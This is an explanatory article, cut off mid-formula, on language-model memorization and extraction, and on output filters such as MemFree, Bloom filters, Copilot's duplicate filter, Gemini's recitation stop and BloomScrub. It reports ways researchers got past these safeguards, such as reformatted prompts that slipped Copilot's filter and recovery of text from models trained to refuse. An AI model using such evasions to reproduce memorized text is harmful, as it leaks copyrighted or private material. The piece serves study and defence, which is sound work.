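# Blocking Memorized or Harmful Text at the Output versus Removing It from the Model

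## What does it mean for a model to memorize text, and where can the text be stopped?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of text. Most of what they produce is new, but sometimes a model repeats part of its training text almost word for word, such as a news article, a page of a novel or somebody's phone number. Models can also produce text that appeared in no single document but that the developer still wants to prevent, such as a false accusation against a real person or instructions for making a weapon.

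Developers deal with this in two broad ways. A string-level patch is a rule outside the model that blocks or alters output matching listed words or passages, so any memorized passage stays in the model. A weight-level fix changes the training data, the training process or the finished model, with the aim of altering what the model itself holds. It is supposed to remove the passage, but it can cost far more than a patch. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining a large model without the offending data as often prohibitively expensive. Which approach suits a case depends partly on how a model comes to hold a passage.

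### How a model holds a passage without a file of it

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 1, which Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how strongly each part of a network of simple calculations influences the next. Given some text, the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will give "time" a very high probability after "once upon a".

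Training adjusts a model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next in the training text more probable. Mostly this teaches the model general regularities of language and fact. But if the adjustment goes far enough for a particular passage, each of its tokens becomes highly probable in turn, and the model reproduces the whole passage. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that for a 50-token passage to appear even once in a thousand attempts, its tokens need an average probability (a geometric mean) of about 0.87. Ordinary prose rarely comes near that, because at most points it could continue in several ways.

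A model can memorize text without storing it as a file. A computer disk keeps each file in its own location, which is recorded in an index. A model has no such index, as Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) explain in *The Files are in the Computer*. Each passage may depend on many weights, which may also contribute to many other passages and ideas. Nobody can open a large model and list what it has memorized, or find a given paragraph and delete it.

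### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann separate three things that people often run together. A model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from it, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Regurgitation is the appearance of such a copy in the model's output, whether or not the user wanted it. Extraction is regurgitation that the user set out to cause. Memorization is therefore a property of the weights and dates from training, while regurgitation and extraction are events that happen when somebody uses the model. (Whether the law counts the weights themselves as a copy is a separate question.)

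The *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in December 2023, shows why the distinction between memorization and extraction matters. Given the opening of a *Times* article, GPT-4 continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts. That could affect whether the episode counts as extraction, but the model had still memorized the text, because the continuation was not in the prompt and had to come from the weights.

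A model can reproduce training text without having memorized it. A chatbot that repeats a sentence on request is copying the prompt, and Cooper and Grimmelmann found that ChatGPT repeated a text they had made up just as well as a famous one. An output can also be recognizable without being memorized. A generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford is not memorized, because no such picture existed for the model to copy.

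Google Books is a rough analogy for a model with an output filter. Google has scanned whole books but displays only snippets, and it permanently withholds one complete page in ten. The withheld pages are still in its database, much as memorized text is still in a model when a filter blocks it from the output.

### The 50-token test

Researchers can't read a memorized passage directly from a model's weights, so they measure memorization by prompting the model and checking its output. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, 2022) took sequences from a model's training data, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each, and let it continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. They counted a sequence as extractable if the model's 50 tokens matched the original exactly. The standard version today uses 100-token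 sequences, with the first 50 tokens as the prompt and the last 50 as the text to match. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of procedure as the most common, both in research and in the reports that companies publish with new models.

Fifty tokens come to about 25 English words, more than a typical sentence. The length matters because a model can sometimes complete a short passage it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from later articles that the model cannot have memorized. When the model had only ten tokens to complete, it matched 7.5% of the training passages but also about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent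 memorization was just predictable text. With 50 tokens, it matched almost none of the new passages and 0.74% of the training passages.

A match at 50 tokens is therefore good evidence of memorization, but a failure to match is much weaker evidence against it, because the amount of context alone can change the result. In a sample that Carlini and colleagues weighted towards long and often-repeated text, a model with 6 billion weights completed 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

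The test also checks only one answer and counts only an exact match. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues show how both conditions can mislead with a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B's most probable continuation differs slightly from the book, so the passage fails the test. Yet when the model samples among likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, it produces the exact wording about once in seven attempts. Someone who asked 20 times would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At least 72% of all continuations are within five token edits of the original, including exact matches.

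The standard test found that OLMo 2 32B had memorized 0.61% of 10,000 Wikipedia sequences in extractable form. The figure rose to 2.57% when the researchers counted every sequence the model had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing with only small differences, such as spacing or a few words. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, had already warned that company reports for Gemini and Llama could differ substantially from what users encounter, because they rely on the single greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at each step.

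A model can memorize much more text than a user can get out of it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues compared the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gives to *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in its training data, with those it gives to a later book by the same author. They counted a passage of the older book as memorized if it was more probable than anything in the newer book's own prose. The model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by this measure, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, passages just above the threshold for memorization would take several times the age of the universe to appear. A developer who has promised to remove the book cannot ignore those passages, but one concerned only with what users see might reasonably do so, at least until someone finds a better way to extract them.

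### Where a developer can act

A developer has five main chances to keep a passage from reaching a user, the first when the training data are assembled and the last when the answer is ready.

| Point of action | What the developer does | Kind of fix |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes passages, or removes repeats of them | Weight-level |
| Training run | Limits how far single examples can shape the weights | Weight-level |
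| Finished weights | Applies refusal training or unlearning | Weight-level, though the text may remain |
| Token selection | Bars tokens that would complete a listed passage | String-level |
| Finished output | Compares the answer with a list and withholds or alters it | String-level |

A system can also screen requests before they reach the model. Like an output filter, a request filter sits outside the model's weights.

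The training data is the only place where a passage still has a specific location, so a developer can search for it and delete it, much as in a database. A document deleted before training cannot influence the weights. Bogen and colleagues caution that deletion does not guarantee what the model will output, because the model generalizes from the remaining data and may still produce something that resembles the deleted material. Deduplication is a milder measure that removes extra copies of a passage before training. It works because models memorize repeated text far more often than text that appears only once.

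During training, a developer can use differentially private methods, which put a mathematical limit on how much any single example changes the resulting model. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) called these methods the gold standard for preventing memorization of individual examples, but added that they produced worse models and that no leading large language model of the time used them. Model size also affects memorization; in the weighted sample of Carlini and colleagues, a model ten times larger memorized 19 percentage points more of the text.

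After training, the developer can still adjust the weights. Unlearning is meant to make the model behave as if it had never seen a chosen set of training examples, called the forget set. Refusal training is meant only to make the model likely to decline certain kinds of request, by training it on examples of those requests paired with replies that decline them.

Refusal training can change a model's weights without removing a memorized passage. Its objective is to make a refusal more probable after a particular kind of request, which doesn't require the passage to become less probable in other contexts. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore treats trained refusal as a change in behaviour and objects to calling it unlearning.

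Cooper and Grimmelmann recount that OpenAI said it had trained its models not to give out memorized text, but that a team led by Google DeepMind researchers then recovered more of it from ChatGPT 3.5 than from any other model the team tested. Ahmed and colleagues also recovered book text from two commercial models that had at first refused to supply it.

This outcome is called suppression, meaning that the model becomes less likely to say something it still holds. Methods called unlearning can also result in suppression. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues mathematically that this can happen because the last stage of a model, which turns its internal state into words, can become insensitive to a piece of knowledge while the earlier stages still encode it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, observes that some developers deliberately settle for suppression because true removal often means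 modifying every weight.

Filtering during token selection and checking finished output both leave the model's weights unchanged. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that tests, at each step, whether the proposed token would complete an n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) from the training data. If so, the filter sets that token's probability to zero and the model continues with a different one. An output check compares the finished answer with a list of text to block, and if it finds a match, discards the answer or has the model try again. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has a similar setting, which blocks suggestions that match public code. Neither method makes the model less capable of producing a memorized passage, so the passage is blocked only if the filter or check recognizes it.

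### What the developer wants gone

Fixed text, such as a chapter, a song lyric or a password, is the easiest target for a filter to recognize because an original exists. A developer can put the original on a list, search for it in the training data and measure how closely an output resembles it. Exact matching still covers only a small part of the problem, because an output can differ slightly from the original. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Most of these are nonsense that no model would write, but the plausible variants for a whole library would still be too many to list.

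A fact or falsehood about a person is harder to handle, because the same claim can be worded in any number of ways and may also follow from other statements. Yoon and colleagues ask whether forgetting Stephen King would mean forgetting the biographical facts, the novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations as well. The training data do not settle this, so someone has to decide. A model may also have assembled a falsehood from unrelated material, in which case there is no document to delete.

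A harmful capability has no original wording. A model can learn how to synthesize a toxic molecule, an example from Bogen and colleagues, from patterns spread across many documents, most of them harmless and useful on their own. A filter therefore has no passage to match, and a developer who wants to remove the capability has no obvious forget set. It is also unclear where the capability ends. A rule against helping with bombs might cover only step-by-step instructions, or it might extend to much of the chemistry a student needs.

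## How does an output filter recognise and block memorized text?

The simplest string-level patch is a list of forbidden words. A program checks each answer against the list before it reaches the user, and withholds the answer or cuts it short if it contains a listed term. Google has such a filter for its Gemini models. *GenerateContentResponse*, a reference page for developers who use the models through Google's cloud platform Vertex AI, defines the code BLOCKLIST to mean that generation stopped because the output contained a term from a configured list. A similar code covers prompts with listed terms.

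A word list can be written quickly and without a copy of the training data. But the filter blocks a listed word however it is used. If the list contains a person's name, the filter will block a false accusation against that person, but also an accurate biography and any mention of someone else with the same name. A word list is also little use against a memorized news article, because the article's individual words are ordinary. To catch the article, a filter has to look for a run of words that matches the original, which requires a searchable record of the protected text, called an index.

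### Discarding the answer or changing a token

In what Ippolito and colleagues call retroactive censoring, a filter checks each finished answer and the model runs again until one passes. This is easy to add to an existing product because it requires only the model's answers.

Retroactive censoring works worst on the passages a model has memorized most strongly. If a model reproduces a passage in 99% of its attempts, the system will need 100 runs on average to get a different answer. If the system always picks the most probable token, every run produces the same blocked answer and the user gets nothing. The check can also miss partial copies, because its simplest form rejects an answer only when the whole generated sequence appears in the training data. An answer that copies 40 tokens and then diverges from the original would pass.

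The filter that Ippolito and colleagues built, called MemFree decoding, avoids both problems by checking each token as the model chooses it. With n set to 10, as in their experiments, it works as follows:

1. The model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability.
2. The decoding procedure proposes a token, such as the most probable one.
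3. The filter joins this token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram in the list.
4. If the 10-gram is on the list, the filter sets the token's probability to zero, and the procedure returns to step 2 to choose again.
5. If the 10-gram is not on the list, the system adds the token to the text and returns to step 1.

The filter checks only the 10-gram that ends in the new token, because it has already checked the answer's earlier 10-grams. The method also works when the system samples among several likely tokens, because the filter removes the barred ones before sampling.

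Suppose that every word is one token and that the list covers the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The model has written "It was the best of times, it was the" and its next choice is "worst", which would complete a listed run of ten words. The filter rules out "worst", so the model uses its second choice, perhaps "darkest". For the next nine words, every run of ten includes "darkest" and therefore can't match the novel. The model can return to Dickens's wording immediately, and the filter won't block it again until the tenth word after "darkest".

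MemFree guarantees that the answer will contain no new 10-gram from the list. The answer can still look much like the original, because a copy with one word changed in every ten satisfies the rule. Ippolito and colleagues found such near-verbatim copies in their tests.

Checking the output takes very little time. In tests, 10,000 lookups took about 50 milliseconds on one processor core. An answer of 50 tokens needed about 42 lookups on average, which takes roughly a fifth of a millisecond. The filter changed fewer than five tokens in most answers, even though all the prompts came from the training data.

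### Making the list small enough to search

The harder problem is the size of the list. Ippolito and colleagues worked with the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text, which contains tens of billions of different 10-grams. At two bytes per token, storing each 10-gram in full would take 160 bits. They instead used a Bloom filter, a data structure that Burton Bloom described in 1970. It takes far less space because it does not store the n-grams themselves.

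A Bloom filter starts as a row of m bits, all set to 0. It uses k hash functions, fixed formulas that each turn any piece of text into a position in the row. The positions look random, but the same text always gives the same ones. To add an n-gram, the program works out its k positions and sets those bits to 1. To look up an n-gram, it works out the positions and reads the bits. If any bit is 0, the n-gram is not on the list, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the filter reports a match.

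The filter never misses a listed n-gram, because nothing ever turns a bit back to 0. It does sometimes report a match for an n-gram that is not on the list, when other entries happen to have set all of its bits. The chance of such a false positive depends on how full the row is. After N entries, a given bit is still 0 with a probability of about e^(−kN/m). The chance that all k bits of an unlisted n-gram are 1 is therefore about

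(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

Adding hash functions means that more bits have to agree by accident, but it also fills the row faster. The best balance is k = (m/N) × ln 2, which leaves about half the bits at 1. With that choice, a false-positive rate f requires a row of

m = −N × ln f / (ln 2)²

For a false-positive rate of 1%, ln f is about −4.61 and (ln 2)² is about 0.48, which gives 9.6 bits per entry and, after rounding, seven hash functions. A billion n-grams then take 9.6 billion bits, or 1.2 gigabytes. The length of the n-grams doesn't affect this size, because the filter stores only the bits set by their hashes. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would require 14.4 bits per entry, or 1.8 gigabytes for the same billion n-grams.

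Whether a 1% false-positive rate is low enough depends on what the system does with a match. If each lookup has an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a 50-token answer has about a 40% chance of at least one. Under MemFree, the user then gets a slightly different word. A system that rejected the whole answer for any match would wrongly reject about two in five answers of that length. Some answers would never pass, because a phrase that produces a false match does so every time. Such a system needs a much lower false-positive rate, or a second check that compares each match with the actual text.

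Ippolito and colleagues report that a filter holding every 10-gram in the Pile would take 40.5 gigabytes, while one holding only repeated 10-grams took 1.6 gigabytes. At 9.6 bits per entry, these sizes correspond to about 34 billion and 1.3 billion 10-grams.

Models mostly memorize text they have seen many times, so in the experiments the smaller filter listed only 10-grams that occurred at least ten times. Four exact copies still got through, compared with more than 12,000 without the filter, and all four came from passages that occurred fewer than ten times. This is a very good result for widely copied text such as software licences, but it is less reassuring for private information, because a phone number that appears in a single document would not be listed.

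### How long a match has to be

The developer also has to choose n. If n is too small, the filter blocks phrases that nobody would regard as copied. This can happen even when n is ten tokens. Ippolito and colleagues note that their filter blocks "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", and even "supercalifragilisticexpialidocious", because the model splits that word into ten or more tokens.

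To see how much the filter could disrupt ordinary work, researchers checked it for every 10-gram in the reference answers from standard language tests. In BillSum, a collection of US bill summaries, 88.6% of the summaries contained at least one match. The filter would have prevented any model from reproducing those summaries word for word.

That figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because the summaries are long and the filter falsely matches about 1% of unlisted 10-grams. It matched 3.0% of the 10-grams in BillSum, so roughly two-thirds of the matches were real. Many of those would be phrases that are hard to reword, such as "Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974". In a similar set of summaries of scientific papers, 86.8% contained a match, but the filter matched only 1.38% of the 10-grams, so most of the matches were probably false.

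The share of text that the filter matches also varies by language. The vocabulary of GPT-Neo, the model family in these experiments, comes mainly from English text, so the model breaks words in other languages into more pieces. Ten tokens may then cover only two or three words. The filter matched 4.7% of the 10-grams in an English test set and 42.9% in the Russian version.

A developer can reduce these errors by leaving some sources off the list, such as Wikipedia or legislation, or by raising n. But a larger n lets more copying through. With n at 50, the filter misses any copied run of 49 tokens, and even a whole chapter if every 50th token is different. If a short secret, such as a password, has fewer than n tokens, the filter catches it only when the model also copies enough of the surrounding text.

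No single match length n suits a telephone number, a line of standard code and a page of a novel. A developer might reasonably use a short match for a small list of sensitive passages and a longer one for a large library, because a small list causes fewer false alarms.

### GitHub Copilot's duplicate filter

GitHub's filter for Copilot measures matches in characters rather than tokens. In June 2022 GitHub introduced a setting that blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, ignoring spaces and line breaks. GitHub's *Preview*, a blog post about the features planned to follow it, quotes a line of JavaScript that appears word for word in thousands of files because it is the conventional way to start a program with the React library:

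`const root = ReactDOM.createRoot(document.getElementById('root'))`

The line is 65 characters long, well under the limit. A filter that blocked every match of that length would often prevent programmers from using standard code.

GitHub Copilot users with individual plans can now choose whether to allow or block suggestions that match public code, while organizations set the policy for their members. When the setting is on Block, most Copilot products compare each suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters in total, with public code on GitHub. GitHub says users do not see a suggestion if there is a match or near match. It does not say how similar the code must be to count as a near match, and Ippolito and colleagues noted in 2022 that the exact mechanism was not public.

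When the setting is on Allow, Copilot shows the suggestion and tells the user where the matching code came from. If a programmer accepts an inline suggestion, which appears in the editor as they type, the editor's log records the address of each matching file and, if GitHub knows it, the licence. In Copilot Chat, a link to the matches appears with the reply. GitHub says that matches typically occur in fewer than 1% of suggestions. Copilot does not check a suggestion for matches once the programmer has altered it.

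Block does not work everywhere. GitHub's *Application card* names three products that may produce matching code even when the user has chosen it:

- The cloud agent, which carries out programming tasks on its own and submits the changes for review, puts a link to the matching code in its session log.
- Copilot CLI, which works from a computer's command line, may also output matching code. The card does not mention any notice to the user.
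- Spark, which builds web applications from a description, gives no reference to the original source.

GitHub announced the cloud agent's notices in February 2026, in *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing*, which uses the agent's earlier name. The notices help someone credit the original author or check a licence, but they don't block the code. The agent has already written it, so someone has to read the log and decide whether to remove it.

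Copilot's index also limits what the filter can find. It covers all public repositories on GitHub.com, but not private repositories or code hosted elsewhere, so Copilot could reproduce a programmer's work from another website without the filter detecting it. GitHub refreshes the index every few months, so recently published code may be missing.

### Gemini's recitation stop

Google's check for Gemini stops the answer while the model is generating it. The developer's application then receives the code RECITATION, which Google says means the content "may be a recitation from a source". The check applies to both the Gemini API, which developers use to connect their own applications to the models, and Vertex AI. Google has a separate code for generated images. On a newer interface for developers, Google attributes the same kind of stop to "copyright or recitation restrictions".

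Gemini can also deliver a matching passage with a citation instead of stopping. The citation marks where the passage begins and ends and gives the web address of its source. For code, Google's *Generating content* says that the citation must include licence information. In its documentation for Firebase, a platform for building apps, Google describes the cited passages as "recited" from copyrighted material in the model's training data. Google does not explain when Gemini cites a passage and when it stops, and it does not give a minimum match length or describe the index.

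Google's *Troubleshooting guide* tells developers only that the output "may resemble certain data". It recommends making the prompt more distinctive and raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less probable tokens more often. These changes may produce different wording.

Google sends the code to the developer's software, so what the user sees depends on the application. If the application displays text as it arrives, the answer may break off in the middle. A post on Google's developer forum, *finishReason*, describes this happening in a legal assistant built on Gemini 3 Flash. People uploaded their own contracts, leases and police reports to be summarized or analysed. The developer found that recitation stops repeatedly cut off the answers and left users with a generic error message.

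This is one developer's report, and it does not establish what triggered the stops. But leases and contracts contain a lot of standard wording, some of which probably matches published documents. A filter that compares only the output with an index can't tell whether the model copied a passage from the user's upload or had memorized it. To avoid blocking text copied from the upload, the filter would also have to check whether the matching passage was in the prompt.

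### Who holds the protected text

Each of these filters requires somebody to have the protected text, at least for long enough to build the index. This is easy for GitHub, which hosts the repositories it searches, but harder for outsiders. Ippolito and colleagues could use MemFree with GPT-Neo because its training data are public, but not with GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, because theirs are not. A company that builds a product on another developer's model has the same problem if it wants to run its own filter. It may be able to index particular books or documents it already holds, but not everything the model might have memorized.

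The type of index also determines what information a filter can give the user. A Bloom filter does not contain readable text, so a developer could build one and then delete the originals. But it can only indicate whether there is a match, not which document matched. Copilot's licence notices and Gemini's citations require an index that links each passage to its source.

An index is much easier to change than a model. If a publisher asks a developer to protect a new book, the developer can add its n-grams to the list without retraining the model. Removing a book from an ordinary Bloom filter is harder, because different entries share bits, and clearing the bits for one book could make the filter miss passages from another. The developer would have to rebuild the filter from all the text that should stay on the list, and would need to have kept that text or be able to get it again.

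## How much memorized text slips past an exact-match filter?

Suppose a model has memorized a 50-token passage and writes it out with every tenth token changed. Forty-five of the 50 tokens still match the original, but the longest unbroken run of matching tokens is nine, so a filter that checks for runs of ten lets the passage through.

The same arithmetic applies to any n-gram filter. To pass, a copy must differ from the listed text at least once in every run of n tokens, and replacing every nth token is enough. Up to (n − 1)/n of the text can therefore survive. Lowering n reduces this share slowly, from 98% when n is 50 to 90% when n is 10 and 80% when n is 5. If the copy instead inserts an extra token after every n − 1 tokens, the whole original survives.

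This is a limit on what the filter permits, and models might stay well below it. A model that has to change one token could diverge from the original and never return to it. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues tested what happens in practice, first on commercial models and then with their own filter.

### Near copies from Copilot, GPT-3 and PaLM

GitHub Copilot then ran on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. The researchers turned on Copilot's duplicate filter and gave it the opening of a famous function for quickly approximating one divided by a square root, from the video game *Quake*. Copilot stopped without completing the function, as intended. But when the opening had a different comment format or French variable names, Copilot wrote out the rest of the memorized function in the same style.

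Copilot also produced near-verbatim copies from unaltered prompts. Given part of the GNU General Public License, a standard software licence, it continued the text with a misspelled word and some stray capitals, and the filter did not block it. The filter also missed continuations that differed from the original only in spacing, even though it was meant to ignore whitespace. The researchers suspected that the model had replaced tabs with spaces. These individual examples show that the 2022 filter could miss near copies, but not how often it did.

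The next test ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and two sizes of Google's PaLM without a filter. The researchers wanted to know whether the models would continue a reformatted text from memory, since a filter that compared exact characters would miss such a continuation. They gave each model the first 100 words of licences, famous speeches, monologues, novels and song lyrics, once in their normal form, once with doubled spaces, once in lower case and once in capitals.

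Reformatting the prompt weakened recall in the later version of GPT-3, but often not by much. The model closely continued 30 of 42 licences from the normal text, 25 from double-spaced text, 25 from lower case and 13 from capitals. For 100 famous speeches, the figures in the same order were 12, 6, 11 and 3. The older version was more sensitive to reformatting, and continued 20 speeches from the normal text but only one from the double-spaced version.

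To decide which continuations were close enough to count as memorized, the researchers used BLEU, a score designed for machine translation. It measures what share of a text's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in a reference text. A perfect match scores 1, and the researchers set the threshold at 0.75. If each token is one word, the example at the start of this section matches on 45 of 50 single words, 40 of 49 pairs, 35 of 48 triples and 30 of 47 runs of four. The geometric mean of those shares is about 0.76, so the passage would narrowly count as memorized.

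### What MemFree left behind

Ippolito and colleagues then tested MemFree, their 10-gram filter, on GPT-Neo. They took 30,000 passages from the training data, grouped by how often each occurred, and gave the model 50 tokens of each. The model wrote the next 50. They repeated this with four models ranging from 125 million to 6 billion weights.

MemFree removed nearly all the exact copies and also made the answers less similar to the originals. Larger models produced closer copies without the filter, but with it the BLEU score stayed at around 0.6 for every model size. Answers that had not resembled the original barely changed. The filter often did more than its rule requires because blocking a token led the model to write different text afterward.

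In other cases the model made a small change and kept copying, writing "Wildife" for "Wildlife" in a passage about lead ammunition and "claims" for "claim" in a food regulation. In another, the filter forced a change to the start of a link, but the model still produced an email address after it. Many of the closest copies were lists of numbers, which matter less than a page of a novel unless the numbers are private. In 0.16% of cases the filter raised the similarity score by more than 0.1, because the model's replacement token led it back towards the original text.

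The researchers repeated the experiment with Pythia, another family of models trained on the same collection. Pythia produced more near copies than GPT-Neo, and MemFree was slightly less effective on it.

### How many near copies are there?

The amount depends heavily on what counts as a copy. Ippolito and colleagues also ran the models without a filter and counted every answer that scored above 0.75 as memorized. In the worst case, this doubled the measured memorization, so a check for exact 50-token copies would have missed half of it.

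They warn in the main text that this threshold could count too much or too little as memorized, and that a human judge might not regard every answer above it as copied. They are more confident in an appendix, where they report that every example they examined above 0.75 was unambiguously memorized, as were some lower-scoring ones.

For code, newer evidence supports the more cautious view. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares a model trained on a set of functions with a reference model that was not. At the same threshold, OLMo-3-32B closely reproduced 1.6% of the Python functions in one collection, but the reference model reproduced 1.2%. For only 0.5% of the functions did the trained model produce a match when the reference model did not. Most of the apparent copying was therefore code that a model could write without having seen the original. Such matches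 probably matter less for prose, because programmers often solve the same small problem in almost the same way.

Cooper and colleagues (2026) measure near copying in a way that also takes account of chance. They define a passage's near-verbatim extraction risk as the total probability of every continuation within a set number of edits of the original:

risk = sum of P(continuation | opening), over all continuations within ε edits

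An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token, and the main experiments allow five edits in 50 tokens. That permits trillions of variants, too many to add up, and reliably estimating a risk of one in a thousand by sampling would take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead keep the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of the near copies that remain at the end. This takes about as much computation as 20 attempts. Because the search can miss near copies, every figure it gives is a lower bound on their total probability.

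For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the method separates the effect of allowing small differences from the effect of looking beyond the model's single most probable answer:

| Share of 10,000 passages extracted | Exact copies only | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Total chance of at least 1 in 1,000 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small differences raises the amount of text counted as memorized, regardless of the sampling method. The rates stayed close to zero on articles written after the model's training data ended, so chance resemblance does not explain the increase.

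The effect was especially strong for *The Great Gatsby*. The largest Llama 2 model had 4,324 extractable passages from the novel, but an exact test missed 1,606 of them because they counted only when near copies were included. For 1,289 of those, the model had no chance of producing the exact wording when it sampled from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. The chance of a near copy averaged 8.6% across the 1,606 passages and reached 86% for one of them. The near copies typically differed from the original by as little as a space after a dash. In the smallest Llama 2 model, an exact test missed only 76 passages.

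A filter that looked for the exact 50-token passage would miss all 1,289 of those passages, but a 10-gram filter would catch far more of them. A copy with four or fewer edits keeps at least 46 of the original tokens in at most five stretches, so at least one stretch is ten tokens or longer. Only a copy with five well-spaced edits could get past the 10-gram filter. The *Gatsby* results are therefore a strong argument against long match lengths but a much weaker one against filters in general.

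Exact comparison becomes even less useful as the output gets longer. Ahmed and colleagues worked with book-length outputs and found it too strict to use for texts of thousands of tokens.

### Why paraphrase is a different problem

Unlike a near-verbatim copy, a paraphrase keeps the content but changes the author's wording, and a developer may have no reason to block it. US copyright law protects a work's expression, but not the facts and ideas in it. The Supreme Court established this for facts in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), although an original selection or arrangement of facts can still be protected. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and pictures may be protected while the method of cooking a dish is not.

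A filter that blocked everything with the same meaning as a listed news article would also block accurate reports of the same event, including any that drew on other sources. But a close paraphrase may still infringe copyright, because courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, not whether their wording is identical. Cohen describes the tests for similarity as vague and different from one jurisdiction to another.

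A filter that blocks only the original sentence does little to protect privacy. If a model reveals somebody's medical diagnosis, the wording makes little difference to the harm.

### Fuzzy matching

The filter would catch more if it tolerated small differences. The simplest way is to convert both texts to lower case and ignore spaces and punctuation when comparing them. That would deal with most of the reformatted speeches and with the stray spaces in *Gatsby*.

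Detecting misspellings and substituted words requires a measure of distance, such as the number of edits between two texts. A Bloom filter cannot provide one, because changing a single character in an n-gram gives it different positions in the filter. But a system can look for shorter exact matches and then compare the surrounding passage with the original. A 50-token copy with five edits always has at least eight consecutive unchanged tokens, so an index of 8-grams would find every such copy. The developer would need to keep the original text in readable form, and the system would have to check many more ordinary phrases.

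Deciding how much difference to tolerate is harder. A filter that blocked everything above 0.75 on BLEU would have rejected 1.2% of the reference model's attempts at those Python functions, although that model had not trained on them. The figure for Rust in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* is 4.3%. Ippolito and colleagues warned in 2022 that using their threshold as a filter could cause many false alarms.

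Fuzzy matching can also miss copies. If a model copies a program but renames all its variables, each renamed occurrence counts as an edit, and the total can exceed any reasonable limit. Ippolito and colleagues suggest borrowing from plagiarism detectors, which look for reworded and rearranged text. But they doubt that anyone can anticipate every style in which a model might reproduce a passage, and they expect the problem to grow as models become more capable.

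### Rewriting the flagged passage

A system can also use a match as a reason to rewrite the answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, describe a method called BloomScrub, which works as follows:

1. The model writes an answer.
2. A Bloom filter checks every run of 25 characters, ignoring case, spacing and punctuation, and joins overlapping matches into longer quotations.
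3. If any quotation reaches a set length, a second model receives the answer and a list of the quotations, with instructions to reword them.
4. The system checks the new version and repeats the rewriting if necessary.
5. If a long quotation remains after a fixed number of attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

The researchers tested BloomScrub on Llama 3.1 8B after training the model further on news articles, including 28,000 from the *New York Times*. Without protection, around 20% of the answers contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. BloomScrub reduced that to 0.0% for the *Times* articles and 0.1% for a set from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Quotations of more than 50 characters still appeared in 10.9% of answers for the *Times* articles and 5.6% for the CNN and *Daily Mail* set. Both figures fell to zero when the system could refuse to answer.

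MemFree did less well in the same tests. Its longest match with the true continuation of a *Times* article was 73 characters, compared with 54 for BloomScrub and 542 for the unprotected model. More importantly, MemFree's answers stayed much closer to the originals overall. It changes one token at a time, while a rewriting model can reword the whole sentence. Rewriting also barely reduced the answers' relevance, from 3.0 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

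However, BloomScrub's guarantee has the same weakness as any exact-match filter. It covers only quotations longer than the limit. With a limit of 50 characters, a text that differs from the original in every 50th character would satisfy it. The tests suggest that BloomScrub's answers are less similar to the original than that, but the guarantee does not ensure it. Zhang and colleagues say that certified protection against copying that contains no long quotations remains an open problem.

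The guarantee can also block text that nobody would want to remove. The name "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is 62 characters long and appeared in the news articles. The rewriting model can leave such a name unchanged, and many of the long quotations that remained contained long names. But a system that refuses whenever a 50-character match remains will also refuse any answer that needs the name. Each round of rewriting also requires another model run, and stricter limits need more rounds.

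### Anchored Decoding

All of these methods need a list of protected text. Another approach is to limit how far a model can depart from one that has never seen that text. It relies on a condition called near access-freeness, which Vyas, Kakade and Barak introduced in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). In the United States, someone who alleges copying has to show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. The condition therefore compares a model with a "safe" model that had no access to the work. In its strict form, it requires that for every prompt

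P(copy) ≤ 2^k × P_safe(copy)

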